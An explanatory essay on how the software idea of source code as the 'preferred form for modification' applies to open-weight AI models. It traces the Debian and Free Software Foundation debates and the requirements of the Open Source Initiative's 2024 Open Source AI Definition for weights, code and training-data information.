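# What an open-weight AI release must disclose under open-source definitions

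## Open weights, source code and the preferred form for modification

Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight AI model, which are the numbers it learns in training and which determine its output. The developer can withhold everything else, including the training text, the training code and the results of any safety tests. "Open source" is an older term from software, and it requires more. People who receive an open-source program must also be able to get its source code, the version that programmers write and edit, with permission to use, change and share it. Many people nevertheless call any model they can download "open source".

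Free-software developers have long defined source code as the preferred form for modification, meaning the form of a work that someone would choose to start from to change it. The Free Software Foundation, which campaigns for users' control over their software, put this definition into a licence in 1989. If the same definition applies to AI models, it determines what a developer must disclose for a release to count as open source. It also affects how much outsiders can learn about a model's dangers, although that was not its purpose.

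### From raw text to a download

Most current AI models are neural networks. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) describes a network as layers of small processing units, with a weight for the strength of each connection. Training adjusts these weights in stages to reduce the model's mistakes.

Suppose a gardening society wants a model that answers questions about plants. It collects ten gigabytes of text from public web pages, magazines and members' letters. The magazines' publisher lets the society train on them but not republish them, and in the letters members mention their addresses and illnesses. Volunteers delete duplicates and remove instructions for making a banned pesticide. To produce the training data, a program then splits the remaining text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each token a number.

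Next the society writes its training code. This program sets up a network with 100 million weights, all random at first. It feeds in a stretch of text, compares the network's prediction of the next token with the actual next token, and shifts the weights slightly to make the actual token more likely. After millions of repetitions, the network can continue a sentence about roses in plausible English. This long first training on a very large body of text is called pretraining, and the result is called a base model. The society's run takes a few days on a handful of chips. For the large general-purpose models that Bengio and colleagues survey, pretraining takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips.

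During the run, the training code saves a copy of the weights, called a checkpoint, every few hours. Checkpoints protect the work against a power cut, and together they record how the model changed.

A base model continues text, so it may respond to a question about greenfly with five more questions about greenfly. The society therefore adds post-training, the later training that shapes the model's behaviour. It writes 20,000 questions with good answers and trains the model further on them. A few hundred of these examples teach the model to refuse by showing it declining to explain how to poison a neighbour's dog. Volunteers then compare pairs of answers, and another round of training rewards the kind they prefer.

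Finally, the society uploads the weights. The file is 200 megabytes at two bytes per weight, a fiftieth of the size of the original text. The society also posts a short program that runs the model and a licence that lets anyone use and change it. It keeps the text, the training code, the checkpoints and the 20,000 questions on its own disks. This is an open-weight release. If the society had also kept the weights and only let people send questions to the model over the internet, the release would be closed-weight.

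A seed merchant downloads the weights and trains the model for an afternoon on 2,000 questions from his customers. This changes how the model behaves, even though he has never seen the magazines. Further training of released weights on a small amount of new data is called fine-tuning. Developers also use the term for parts of their own post-training, where the technique is the same.

### The source rule in software

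Programmers write conventional programs as source code, in a language such as C. A compiler translates the source code into a binary, a file of machine instructions that a computer can run but few people can read. The translation usually discards the names and comments that help programmers understand the code.

The Free Software Foundation's *What is Free Software?* lists four freedoms that a program's users must have: to run it for any purpose, to study and change it, to pass on copies, and to pass on changed versions. These are often shortened to use, study, modify and share. The Foundation treats access to source code as a precondition for changing a program and publishing the result.

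The requirement to provide source code stops a developer from granting permission to change a program while withholding the means. For example, a shop's till program might set the sales tax at 20 per cent. If the rate rises to 21, someone with the source can change the number and recompile the program in a minute. Without the source, they would have to find every place the rate appears among perhaps a million instructions in the binary. A shopkeeper who has only the binary will therefore still depend on the author for every change, even if the licence gives full permission to alter it.

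The Free Software Foundation's *GNU General Public License, version 1* (GPL, February 1989) defines source code as "the preferred form of the work for making modifications to it", a phrase that versions 2 and 3 keep. Anyone who distributes a compiled program under the licence must include either the complete source or a written offer, valid for at least three years, to provide it. Someone who received only the binary and passes it on non-commercially may instead pass on what they know about where to get the source. The GNU Project's *Applying Copyleft To Non-Software Information* extends the licence to any work that copyright can cover, and says the same definition fits every kind of work, though what counts as source differs between them.

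Whether a file counts as source code depends on how people work with it. In the Free Software Foundation's reading, the source of a developer's version of a program is whatever form that developer changes to develop it. A legible text file can therefore fail to qualify. Bison, for example, is a tool that turns a short grammar into a long C program. *Missing source code for non-software works in free GNU/Linux distributions*, an essay on such borderline cases, points out that this C code is usually not the source, because the developer edits the grammar instead.

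Debian, a volunteer project that builds a free operating system, ratified its Free Software Guidelines on 5 July 1997. Point 2 requires a program to include source code but does not define the term (Debian, 2022). Bruce Perens, who had drafted the guidelines, later removed the references to Debian to create the Open Source Definition, which the Open Source Initiative maintains. Point 2 of the current version, 1.9 of March 2007, defines source code as "the preferred form in which a programmer would modify the program". It bans intermediate forms, such as the output of a translator, and deliberately obfuscated code, such as a listing in which the author has replaced every meaningful name with a random string. The Open Source Initiative's *The Open Source Definition (Annotated)* (2006) explains that modification must be easy because programs cannot evolve without it. Point 6 forbids any restriction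 on fields of use. The term "open-weight" carries no such condition, so a developer can let anyone download an open-weight model while forbidding commercial use.

Debian has filled the gap in its guidelines through practice. According to the Debian Wiki, its archive team, which decides what enters the system, reads point 2 as requiring source for every package. The team's published grounds for rejection include compressed JavaScript libraries that arrive without the original files (an entry from October 2011). Since January 2012 they have also covered packages that use a certain build script, because most of the script's code is stored as a compressed block. Both kinds of file run, but neither is in the form a programmer would choose to edit.

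In *Back to basics* (2025), a discussion among readers of the news site LWN about a withdrawn Debian resolution on AI, a commenter called Wol objected that nobody can enforce a licence against the person who granted it, and that someone who shares everything they have has done enough. Another commenter, farnz, replied that Debian enforces nothing against an author when it declines to classify a work as free. The same reasoning applies to AI models, which are often published by the company that trained them. An open-source definition can only determine whether such a release counts as open source, not force the company to hand over its data.

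### When nobody kept the original

Programmers normally keep their source code. It is less clear what counts as source for pictures and recordings. *The application of DFSG#2 to firmware and other data*, the text of a 2006 Debian proposal published by LWN, acknowledges that "source" is often poorly defined for anything that is not a program.

An artist might build an icon in Photoshop, in a file that keeps the lettering, shadow and background on separate layers, and then export it as a flat GIF. Moving the lettering takes seconds in the layered file, but in the GIF someone has to repaint whatever lay behind it. In June 2003, a Debian mailing list discussed what happens when the layered file is gone. Mark Rafn described icons whose creator had preferred to work in the layered files. Rafn had since edited the GIFs and no longer had the originals. Thomas Bushnell answered that the layered file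 was still the source. Another message in the thread (2003) gave a reason for preferring the layered file, which anyone can turn into the flat version by a simple conversion. Sniffen (2003), in *Re: Defining 'preferred form for making modifications'*, wrote that "it depends" whether Rafn could ever release his GIF freely. The relevant factors were whether the copyright holder minds, whether Rafn really lacks the layered file, and whether he deleted it to avoid releasing it.

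Sometimes a more editable version never existed. If a musician records a whole band through one microphone, the result is a single track, with no separate recording of the drums. Finney (2012), also writing on a Debian list, argued that the preferred form must be one that actually exists. That is plainly right for the one-microphone recording, but it gives an odd result when files are lost. A participant in *Re: Source files* (2015) gave the example of a programmer who releases only the binaries of a C++ program and, five years later, loses the memory stick with the code. Under Finney's rule, the binaries then become source. Another participant worried about authors who would falsely claim such a loss.

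These cases are easier to sort if the purpose of the rule is to put the author and the public in the same position, which is how pabs, another participant in the LWN discussion, understands free software. An author who keeps a better version back has clearly not released free software. If the author threw the better version away on purpose, so that everyone is equally badly off, pabs finds the answer debatable; if it was lost for some other reason, the answer depends on the circumstances. Debian applied this reasoning in at least one case, when it accepted two old adventure games, *Beneath a Steel Sky* and *Flight of the Amazon Queen*, although the tools that produced their data no longer exist. According to the note Debian ships with them, the games' creators are in the same situation as Debian's users, and the rule is meant to prevent the creator from holding a "monopoly". The note adds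 that the data would have failed the test under the GPL. The games' own licence is permissive and doesn't include that test.

Not everyone accepts equal footing as enough. A commenter in the LWN discussion, danielthompson, would compare the public's position with the author's when making the work, so a lost original would still count against the release. Equal footing is also hard to prove, because outsiders can seldom see what an author kept but did not publish. According to the essay on missing source code, only the author can know whether a given text is the source.

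Debian tried to settle the definition of source by vote in October 2006. Debian's *General Resolution* (2006) on point 2 described source as the form that a copyright holder or developer "would actually use for modification". It would have required that form for all programs and strongly recommended it for other works. It lost to the option of further discussion by 149 votes to 136. In the same fortnight the developers voted on firmware, the programs that run inside hardware devices. Debian had some of these programs only as binaries. Debian's *General Resolution* (2006) on firmware put a timely release of the system ahead of removing all firmware that lacked source, and it beat further discussion by 271 votes to 42.

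### The question for a published model

The hyphenation patterns in the typesetting program TeX are an old but close parallel to an AI model. Franklin Liang's algorithm derives them from a dictionary of hyphenated words, which is not public. The 4,447 patterns for English find 89.3 per cent of the hyphens in that dictionary. People edit such patterns directly, but the dictionary would be more useful to someone developing a different algorithm. The essay on missing source code calls the patterns "a source" but not "the source".

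The gardening society's model is the same kind of case, with 100 million weights in place of 4,447 patterns. The weights resemble a binary because a machine produced them from other material and nobody can read them line by line. They also resemble source because the seed merchant started from them to change the model, and the society might well do the same to correct a bad answer about pruning. But unlike the man who lost his Photoshop files, the society still has the text, the training code and the checkpoints, and can go back to them when fine-tuning is not enough.

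A published model may come with full permission to modify it without making clear whether its source is the weights, the training code, the data or some combination. When the Open Source Initiative began work on a definition for AI, "nobody had a clear answer" to this question, according to its *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions*. It published its answer, the Open Source AI Definition, in October 2024, but developers have continued to argue about what counts as a model's source.

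## Which parts of a model people need in order to change it

Some developers say a model's source is its weights, others say it is the training data and code, and a third answer is that it depends on the change someone wants to make. The seed merchant needed only the weights to adapt the gardening society's model for his customers, but a member who wants her letters removed from the model needs the society to go back to the training text.

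Red Hat, which sells Linux systems to businesses, favours the weights as the preferred form for modifying a model. It argues that training data alone does not fit that description, because there is so much of it and any one item has only a tenuous link to how the model behaves. The opposite view compares training data to source code and the finished model to the compiled program, a comparison Pappacoda (2025) set out in *why you cannot apt install an llm yet*, a talk on packaging models for Debian. Stefano Zacchiroli, a computer scientist and Debian developer, suggested in May 2025 that models might be the first case of one artefact with several "source codes". People who fine-tune a model would prefer a different one from people who retrain it.

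### Equal footing or a form people can inspect

Part of the disagreement comes from two readings of the rule itself. One, held by pabs, is that the public should be on an equal footing with the original developer. Sam Hartman drafted a Debian resolution along these lines in May 2025. It would have accepted a model's weights together with fine-tuning tools if the developer actually changes the model by further training, but not if the developer keeps a more preferred form private. The gardening society would fail this test because only it can return to its text and checkpoints.

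On the other reading, source must also let people see how something was made. Russ Allbery, another Debian developer, wrote that source should be auditable and transparent, and should reveal to humans or their tools how the software is constructed. He could not learn from the weights, for example, what choices someone made when labelling the data. He would require the data even if the developer had never kept it.

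A release can satisfy one reading and fail the other. If a privacy rule had required the society to delete the letters it trained on, nobody would have a better starting point than the public, but nobody could inspect the letters either. If the society had instead published all its text and code but withheld a checkpoint it uses to make its own corrections, outsiders could see how it made the model, but the society would still have a head start.

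Equal footing also depends on whose way of modifying a model sets the standard. In February 2025 Sam Johnston argued on a Debian list that no one can dictate what practitioners prefer, and that a free release must include the training data because some of them will use it. Someone replied that Debian does not work that way. Johnston's rule is demanding because someone will always want another file. But if only the developer's practice counts, a developer who never retrains can withhold the data from people who would.

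### Seven kinds of change

| Change | What people usually start from | What the original data adds |
|---|---|---|
| Adding a skill | Weights and new examples | Old examples to mix in, so that the model forgets less |
| Compressing the model | Weights, sometimes with a small sample of text | A sample that matches the training text |
| Changing tone or refusals | Weights and new examples | A view of what the developer taught the model |
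| Replacing the tokenizer | Weights and a large body of text | Text like that from which the model first learned |
| Removing one person's records | Data and code, or weights for an approximation | The records themselves, and certainty that they are gone |
| Removing a body of knowledge | Data and code, or weights for an approximation | The chance to leave the material out from the start |
| Correcting a mislabelled dataset | The dataset | The labels, which exist nowhere else |

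**Adding a skill.** The seed merchant added a skill with 2,000 questions and an afternoon of fine-tuning. Many people leave the original weights unchanged and train an adapter, a small set of extra weights that works alongside them. New training can weaken old abilities. Mixing in some of the original training text helps prevent this, though similar public text is often enough.

**Compressing the model.** Quantization stores each weight with fewer bits. The society's 200-megabyte file shrinks to about 50 megabytes at four bits per weight instead of sixteen. *OpenMarkX* (2025) describes two families of methods, neither of which requires the training data. One uses the weights alone, and the other adjusts the result with a small calibration set.

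It also matters whether a developer publishes the original weights or only compressed ones, because compression is hard to undo. A four-bit number can take only sixteen values, and fine-tuning often moves a weight by less than the gap between two neighbouring values. *Scale-QLoRA* (2026) examines models that are public only in four-bit form. It reports that an obvious way of merging an adapter into such a model, choosing the four-bit weights closest to the fine-tuned ones, can return the original model almost unchanged. Two models merged this way scored 75.6 and 74.4 per cent, against 74.0 and 73.9 before fine-tuning. A merge that preserved most of the gain reached 89.4.

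Developers can work around this problem by including the rounding in the training, as *Fix How It Acts, Not How It Thinks* (2026) does with a model that its vendor had released at mixed precision. But if a developer has a sixteen-bit copy and publishes only the four-bit one, the public does not have the preferred form, even if weights count as source.

**Changing tone or refusals.** The society's model learned from a few hundred examples to decline questions about poisoning a dog. If it also declines to tell a worried parent whether foxgloves are poisonous, someone can fine-tune it on a few hundred examples of helpful answers. The same method will also remove the refusal about the dog. Anyone who wants to redo all the post-training would do better to start from the base model, but the society did not publish it.

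**Replacing the tokenizer.** The tokenizer is the program that splits text into tokens. The society's tokenizer might break Latin plant names into many fragments, which makes them slow to process. A network holds a row of weights for each token in its vocabulary, so a new token has no row. Someone can copy the rows for tokens that the old and new tokenizers share, fill each missing row with the average of the rows for the old fragments, and then continue training until the model's performance levels off. This method starts from the existing weights but needs far more text than the merchant used.

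**Removing one person's records.** Suppose a society trained a model on letters that contain a member's address. Fine-tuning can teach the model not to repeat the address. Researchers call attempts to remove the effect of particular data "unlearning". But nobody can identify which weights came from one letter, so an outsider who starts from the weights cannot be sure that nothing remains. The sure method is to delete the letters and train again. If the society knows when its training code first read the letters, it can restart from the last checkpoint before that instead of from the beginning.

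Fine-tuning a model to stop explaining how to make a banned pesticide often hides the knowledge without erasing it. The society's volunteers instead removed the instructions from the training text before pretraining. To do the same for another pesticide, an outsider needs the training text and code, and has to pretrain the model again.

**Correcting a mislabelled dataset.** Suppose the society also trains a model to identify plants from 50,000 photographs, and a volunteer has labelled several hundred poisonous foxgloves as comfrey, which some people brew as tea. Someone who has only the weights can notice wrong answers and fine-tune the model on correctly labelled foxgloves, but will find other errors only by testing for them. If they also had the labelled photographs, they could check everything labelled comfrey, correct the mistakes and retrain. The corrected set would also help anyone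 else who trains on it.

Red Hat says the link between any one training item and the finished model is tenuous. That applies well to pretraining on trillions of tokens, but less well to a small labeled dataset, where a few hundred wrong entries can cause a specific, dangerous mistake.

### What retraining costs

A common estimate puts the arithmetic in a training run at 6 × parameters × tokens. Each weight takes part in about two operations when the network processes a token, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the weight takes about four more. For a model with 7 billion parameters and 4 trillion tokens of training text, this gives:

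6 × (7 × 10⁹) × (4 × 10¹²) ≈ 1.7 × 10²³ operations

Full fine-tuning adjusts every weight in the same model. On 10 million tokens of new text it takes:

6 × (7 × 10⁹) × 10⁷ = 4.2 × 10¹⁷ operations

Pretraining therefore takes 400,000 times as much computation as fine-tuning. The number of parameters cancels out, so this is just the ratio between the two amounts of text. A chip that sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second would finish the fine-tuning in about 18 minutes. Pretraining would take 13 years on the same chip, or five days on 1,000 of them.

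The largest models take much more computation to train. Aigars Mahinovs, a Debian developer who argued for treating weights as source, asked in May 2025 whether training data is still the preferred form for modification if using it takes 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips for a month. At the same assumed speed, those chips would perform about 10²⁶ operations, about 600 times as many as the run above.

People fine-tune because it can give them the result they want in 18 minutes, while retraining would take 13 chip-years. But they may still need the training data, because fine-tuning is no substitute for retraining if it leaves the member's letters in the model. The estimate also leaves out uses of the data that involve no training, such as searching it for an address. For small models, retraining is often practical, and the society could repeat its own run in a few days.

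The cost of training does weaken the comparison with layered Photoshop files, though, because flattening those files is far easier than training a model on 4 trillion tokens. Someone who received the data and code without the weights would be worse placed to make most changes. For a large model, a release that supports all seven changes has to include the weights as well as the data and code.

### What people who modify models do

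Most people who share open-weight models use Hugging Face, a website where uploaders can record which model theirs came from. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) uses these records to draw family trees for the 1.86 million models on the site. The trees contain 191,072 pairs of a parent model and a fine-tuned child. Many of the children were modified in turn, and some lines of descent ran to nearly 40 generations.

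IBM's Granite 3.1 is a typical small family, with 146 derived models over five generations. The original had eighteen direct children, of which five were fine-tunes and thirteen quantized copies. Only two of the eighteen, both fine-tunes, had descendants.

More recent counts show the same activity on a larger scale. According to a Hugging Face report quoted by Constellation Research, 151,448 models are derived from Qwen, the Chinese company Alibaba's open-weight family. Between 180 and 210 more appeared each day in the first seven months of 2026. Hugging Face (2026) also reports that its users increasingly make fine-tunes and adapters instead of only downloading other people's models.

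Measured by downloads, compression matters at least as much as fine-tuning. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) analysed 2.2 billion downloads of 851,000 models from Hugging Face. It describes a new layer of intermediaries who quantize, adapt and repackage the original developers' models for users. One such group, lmstudio-community, accounted for 16.4 per cent of downloads of models created in the year to August 2025, and no original developer had a larger share.

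This is good evidence that starting from the weights is normal practice. The records can't show how often people start from data, because a model trained again on a corrected dataset appears in them as a new base model with no parent. Laufer and colleagues acknowledge that they miss relationships nobody logged, and that they treat two sizes of the same Qwen model as unrelated. *The ATOM Report* (2026) has the same limitation, because its main sign of adoption is the same site's records of downloads and base models.

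Another reason people rarely start from a model's training data is that they often do not have it, just as people who receive only binaries rarely edit source code. Longpre and colleagues found that models with disclosed training data fell from 79.3 per cent of downloads in 2022 to 39 per cent in 2025.

After several generations of changes to a model's weights, a user may have little idea what went into the model. Each model on Hugging Face can have a model card, a page that describes what it is and how its developer made it. Laufer and colleagues found that a parent model's card is on average about twice as long as the card of a model derived from it, and that about 30 per cent of derived models have cards with wording that marks them as automatically generated.

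### Debian's attempt to decide

Debian came close to settling the source question by vote in 2025. Its "main" section holds free software and is the official system. "Contrib" holds free software that depends on something outside main, and "non-free" holds software that fails Debian's free software guidelines but that the project may still distribute.

The push for a vote began in October 2024 with a message to a Debian list, *Concerns regarding the "Open Source AI Definition" 1.0-RC2*. The Open Source Initiative was about to accept information about training data in place of the data itself. The message's author objected that if a model released without its training data started inserting advertisements, only the original developer could find the cause and produce a clean version. With ordinary open-source software, anyone could delete the advertisement from the code and recompile.

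Mo Zhou, who works on machine-learning software in Debian, then drafted a resolution on models released under a free licence without their original training data or training program. According to Debian, it would have declared that such models do not comply with the project's guidelines and kept them out of main, without deciding whether they could go into non-free. Eight developers seconded it, and formal discussion opened on 21 April 2025. In an appendix on Debian's site, Zhou accepted that almost no existing model that was useful enough could enter main.

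In *Debian debates AI models and the DFSG*, a reader's comment on LWN, geofft (2025) noted that one developer took the text to mean that the training data must itself be in main. The text could also mean only that the data must be publicly accessible. A model trained on web pages that anyone can read but nobody may republish would pass under the second reading but fail under the first.

Mahinovs made the fullest case that the weights are what people need to change a model. He argued that a company that wants a language model for its own field takes a general one and trains it further, so the "binary" (the weights) is the form it prefers to modify. Recreating the model takes the original data, he wrote, but modifying it does not. He added that a developer stranded on a desert island would be better off with the model than without it. He also compared a model to a settings file that an expert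 has built up through a program's menus and saved as a binary, and argued that nobody would ask for the years of experience behind those settings.

Allbery replied that fine-tuning resembles using a software library without changing it. Almost everyone who uses the C library, on which most Linux programs depend, leaves it unchanged, and changing it is rarely a good idea. Debian still requires its source because people sometimes want to change it. He added that the desert-island argument applies to all proprietary software, since having it is usually better than having nothing. He also distinguished the settings file, which a person made directly, from the weights, which an automated process made. Finally, he was wary of Mahinovs's conclusion because it was so convenient, given how hard it is in practice to treat training data as source.

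If most people fine-tune, the weights belong in the release, but the comparison with software libraries shows that this does not justify leaving out the data. The comparison is weaker when it comes to the resources needed to rebuild. A volunteer can rebuild a library from its source on an ordinary computer, but usually cannot rebuild a large language model even with its data.

GNU Backgammon (gnubg) has training data small enough to use. Debian has shipped the program for many years with a neural network that learned by playing against itself. The network's file is under a megabyte, and the training data is about 80 megabytes. Allbery, who maintained the package, argued in July 2018 that the weights were the preferred form because, as far as he knew, the developers had no special dataset that the package lacked. This equal-footing argument depended on what the developers had kept. Zacchiroli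 asked them for the data in October 2024. Øystein Schønning-Johansen sent it to him privately, and links to it also appeared on the program's mailing list.

Gnubg came up again when another developer asked which packages Zhou's resolution would affect, and Allbery named his own package, gnubg. Zacchiroli reported that the training program seemed to be available under the GPL and the data without any licence. Records of backgammon games may be facts that nobody can own, but Debian normally approves material licence by licence, and Zacchiroli (2025) warned that unlicensed data would need a separate decision each time.

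Allbery found it simplest and most consistent to treat weights as a compiled binary and training data as the source, but he doubted that this was practical. He had often patched gnubg's ordinary code but had never thought of adjusting its training data. Retraining might take more computing power than Debian wanted to use, yet without retraining, nobody would know whether the data was the real source. Even with the right data, randomness in training might produce different weights. He also suspected that some developers would not have kept their data, because they would start afresh if they wanted to retrain.

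Matthew Vernon asked what the preferred form for modification is when a model's developers would retrain it from scratch. For a network that learns from games against itself, it may well be the training program, which can generate new games. But no program can generate the original letters if a model was trained on the society's correspondence.

Hartman proposed his alternative on 5 May. Mahinovs suggested that Debian could more simply endorse the Open Source Initiative's definition. Zhou considered his own text mature but the other options premature, and did not want to force their supporters to write a formal proposal in a hurry. He withdrew his resolution within days, writing that the community was "underprepared to vote on this" and that a vote would have led to a less convincing result. On 8 May, Hartman also withdrew his alternative, which had not attracted enough seconds (*Withdrawing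 my option*, Hartman 2025), and Debian never held the vote.

The argument continued for another week or so. Mahinovs found it very hard to believe that anyone would rather go through gigabytes of raw text by hand than use a script that downloads and formats the data. A developer can add or remove whole sources by changing a few lines of the script. He was probably right about large changes to a web collection. But the script works only while the sources stay online, and correcting the label on one photograph still requires the photograph's record.

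Zacchiroli told Mahinovs that he sympathized with the argument but thought it went too far. He agreed that most modifications, at least for big models, will start from the weights. But he considered it indisputable that the most general way to modify a model requires the full dataset and training pipeline, even if few people can afford to use them. He thought Debian should debate how much to require for its main archive, without pretending that a release with data is no better than one without.

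Writing at length later that month, Allbery accepted that weights are enough for some modifications but not for all. He said that the volume of training data poses serious practical problems but does not justify giving up the requirement for source. He was also concerned about tampering that outsiders could not detect and about the consent of people whose work goes into training.

Of these positions, Zacchiroli's fits the seven changes best. It accounts for the hundreds of thousands of models that people have derived from weights, as well as the letters and the foxgloves. It does not settle where Debian should set the minimum, because that depends on how important the project considers changes that few people make.

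In November 2025 Pappacoda, who had seconded Zhou's resolution, was still asking in public what source code means for a neural network. In February 2026 Thorsten Glaser resubmitted a counter-proposal from the previous year, which included a clause that would make anything written with a model's help no freer than the model. According to a reply on the list, this would ban the Linux kernel and the Python interpreter from Debian.

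Glaser had resubmitted it during a different debate, over whether contributors may use AI in their Debian work. That debate did reach a vote, in August 2026, with eight proposals on the ballot. Debian records that the winner, "Responsible Use of Generative AI", beat "none of the above" by 281 votes to 126. The winning proposal neither endorses nor prohibits AI tools and holds contributors responsible for what they submit. It does not address which files must accompany a model that Debian distributes.

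## What the Open Source AI Definition requires

The Open Source Initiative (2024) released version 1.0 of the Open Source AI Definition on 28 October. The definition describes the preferred form for modifying a model as the weights, the code and information about the training data. A developer can therefore keep some of the data private and still call the release open source.

### Data information, code and parameters

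The data clause begins with a general test. Under Open Source Initiative version 1.0, a developer must give enough detail about the training data for a skilled person to build a "substantially equivalent system". The definition gives no measure of equivalence. It does list three things that the developer must provide:

- a complete description of all the training data, covering its origin, scope and characteristics, and how the developer obtained, selected, labelled, processed and filtered it
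- a list of all the publicly available training data and where to get it
- a list of all the training data that third parties supply and where to get it, even if they charge a fee

The gardening society would have to describe its members' letters. It might record how many there were, which years they came from and how the volunteers cleaned them, but it could keep the letters themselves private. It would also list the addresses of the web pages it used. If the magazines' publisher sells an archive, the society would list that too, and readers could buy their own copy.

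The code clause is stricter. The developer must release the complete source code for training and running the system, and the code must fully specify how the developer filtered the data and trained the system. The clause then lists items including the training settings, the tokenizer and the programs for validation and testing. The list begins with the awkward phrase "For example, if used, this must include", which most naturally means that a developer must publish any listed item it used but need not create the others. The society's volunteers removed the pesticide instructions by hand, so there is no code for that step, and only the description would cover it.

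The older definition for software does not require developers to publish their compilers. The Open Source Initiative explains in its FAQ that it treats training code differently because training code, unlike compilers, does not follow common standards, so a substitute may not do the same job.

For parameters, the developer must release the weights and any other learned settings. The definition lists checkpoints and the final optimizer state (a record of recent adjustments that lets training resume smoothly) only as things a release "might include". The society could withhold every checkpoint and still comply, which would give it a head start over outsiders in removing a member's letters. On this point, the definition does not provide the equal footing that pabs and Hartman wanted.

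The code needs an OSI-approved licence. The data information and the parameters need OSI-approved "terms", a looser word that the OSI chose because it is unclear whether copyright covers weights. These terms can require people to share modified versions under the same conditions, but they cannot restrict how people use the model. A model whose licence forbids commercial use does not meet the definition, however much its developer discloses.

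### Weights published on their own

Version 1.0 sets the same requirements for a system, a model or a set of weights. Anything called "Open Source weights" must come with the data information and the code used to produce the weights, so a company cannot avoid these duties by claiming that it has released only weights and not a whole AI system.

Weights also have a preferred form for modification. Someone who wants to retrain them needs to know how the developer made them, whatever the developer calls the release. The paragraph on weights was added late, between Open Source Initiative drafts 0.0.8 and 0.0.9. Under that paragraph, a model can be open-weight with a permissive licence without having open source weights in the OSI's sense.

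### Four kinds of training data

The FAQ divides training data into four classes by what the law lets a developer do with it. The table applies these classes to the gardening society and compares the FAQ with the definition's text.

| Class of data | The society's example | What the FAQ requires | What version 1.0 requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open: anyone may copy, change and reshare it | The 20,000 questions and answers that it wrote | The data itself | A description, plus a listing if the data is already public |
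| Public: anyone can inspect it while it stays online | Web pages | Full details of where to get it | A description and a listing |
| Obtainable: others can get it, perhaps for a fee | The magazine archive | Full details of where to get it | A description and a listing |
| Unshareable: the developer has an explainable reason not to pass it on | The members' letters | A detailed description | A description |

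The FAQ and the definition differ on whether open data must be released. The society wrote the 20,000 questions itself, including the few hundred examples used to train the model to refuse, and neither privacy nor copyright prevents it from publishing them. According to the FAQ, the preferred form includes "all legally shareable data used in the training process", so the society would have to release the questions. Version 1.0 of the definition requires only a description of them. They would not appear on the list of public data or the list of third-party data, because the society has never made them public and no third party supplies them.

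The OSI has kept to the stricter reading. Its *Report from OSS EU 2025 and AI_dev* (2025) states that the definition requires the complete training data, or detailed information when the data can't be distributed. This reading may not be binding, however. In *The Missing Third Leg*, a thread on the OSI's forum, one participant argued that people must read the definition, its checklist and its FAQ as a single document. Sam replied that if so, they should be a single document, and that an FAQ only informs. Sam's view fits the documents better, since version 1.0 links to the FAQ but does not incorporate it. A developer who withholds shareable data therefore complies with the definition as written but not with the OSI's interpretation of it.

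### How the OSI reached the data clause

The Open Source Initiative (OSI) started work on the definition in 2022. It first proposed a long consultation that would end in 2025, like the one behind version 3 of the GPL, but its partners feared that European regulators would write their own definition in the meantime. The board set a deadline of October 2024. According to the OSI's report on the process, the board also insisted that the definition have real examples of systems that meet it.

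In February 2024, volunteers formed four groups to examine one system each: Meta's Llama 2, the multilingual model BLOOM, the Pythia research models and the image-processing software OpenCV. The volunteers voted on which components people need in order to use, study, modify and share each system. Zhou and Zacchiroli, who later took part in the Debian debate, were both in the Llama 2 group, alongside two Meta employees.

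The OSI added up the votes and sorted the components into grades:

- **Required:** training, validation and testing code, inference code, architecture, parameters and supporting libraries
- **Likely required:** code for preparing the data
- **Maybe required:** training datasets, testing datasets, usage documentation and the research paper
- **Likely not required:** evaluation code, model cards and most other documentation

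The OSI then set the cutoff between "likely" and "maybe", which excluded training datasets from the requirements. It described this cutoff as arbitrary. It wanted to test whether a definition that did not require training datasets would accept models that were clearly not open source, such as Llama.

Critics also disputed the vote count. Only the Llama 2 group could vote −1 against a component. Sam wrote that without these negative votes, the result favoured requiring training data. The OSI replied that it had recounted without them and reached the same result as before.

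Even if the Open Source Initiative (OSI) counted the votes correctly, they could not show whether the volunteers thought people could do without the training data. *The Open Source AI Definition 1.0* describes a method that graded each component by comparing its score with the average. Those grades could rank training code above training data, but they could not show whether the volunteers considered the data necessary. The OSI has since said that some people mistook the vote for democratic representation, but its FAQ still cites the groups' preference for code as a reason for the data clause.

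The early drafts required much less than version 1.0. Draft 0.0.8 listed training datasets as optional components whose inclusion was "appreciated". It also let the skilled person rebuild the system with "the same or similar data". Developers now have to give certain details about their data, which the draft listed only as examples. Draft 0.0.9 kept the "same or similar data" wording and still listed the details only as examples.

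In early October 2024 the Open Source Initiative (OSI) published the first release candidate (RC1) of its definition. This draft made the details compulsory, added the two lists of data sources and dropped the phrase about similar data. In *The Open Source AI Definition RC1 is available for comments*, the OSI admitted that it had failed to make clear the basic requirement that "if you can share the data ..." and said it would look for a better way to express this in the next draft.

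The next draft, RC2, did not require developers to share their data either. The Open Source Initiative changed "a detailed description" of the data to "the complete description", replaced "data cleaning" with "data processing and filtering", and extended the code clause to cover filtering. Version 1.0 kept RC2's data clause word for word. *Open-source definition of AI is here, but data remains point of discussion* (2024), in the trade publication Techzine, reported no material difference between RC1 and version 1.0. This is true of data sharing, which neither version requires. But under RC1 a developer could have described how it cleaned the data without explaining what it had chosen to filter out.

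### The models that passed

Between May and July 2024, volunteers tried the drafts on 13 systems whose developers called them open. Most could not finish, because they could not find the documents they needed online. The OSI published these results:

| Result | Models |
|---|---|
| Passed | Pythia (EleutherAI), OLMo (AI2), Amber and CrystalCoder (LLM360), T5 (Google) |
| Would probably pass with different legal terms | BLOOM (BigScience), StarCoder2 (BigCode), Falcon (TII) |
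| Failed | Llama 2 (Meta), Grok (X), Phi-2 (Microsoft), Mixtral (Mistral) |

These results are weak evidence that any of the five models meets version 1.0. The volunteers worked from drafts 0.0.6 to 0.0.8, before the OSI required a complete description of the data or the two lists. LLM360 assessed its own models, and three of Pythia's four reviewers worked for EleutherAI, which made Pythia. The OSI also had a result in mind when it tested whether a definition that doesn't require training datasets would include Pythia, whose dataset faces a legal challenge in the United States, while excluding Grok, Phi and Llama. The results support the narrower claim that it would, but they don't show that people can make the changes they want without the data, because nobody tried to modify a model as part of the exercise.

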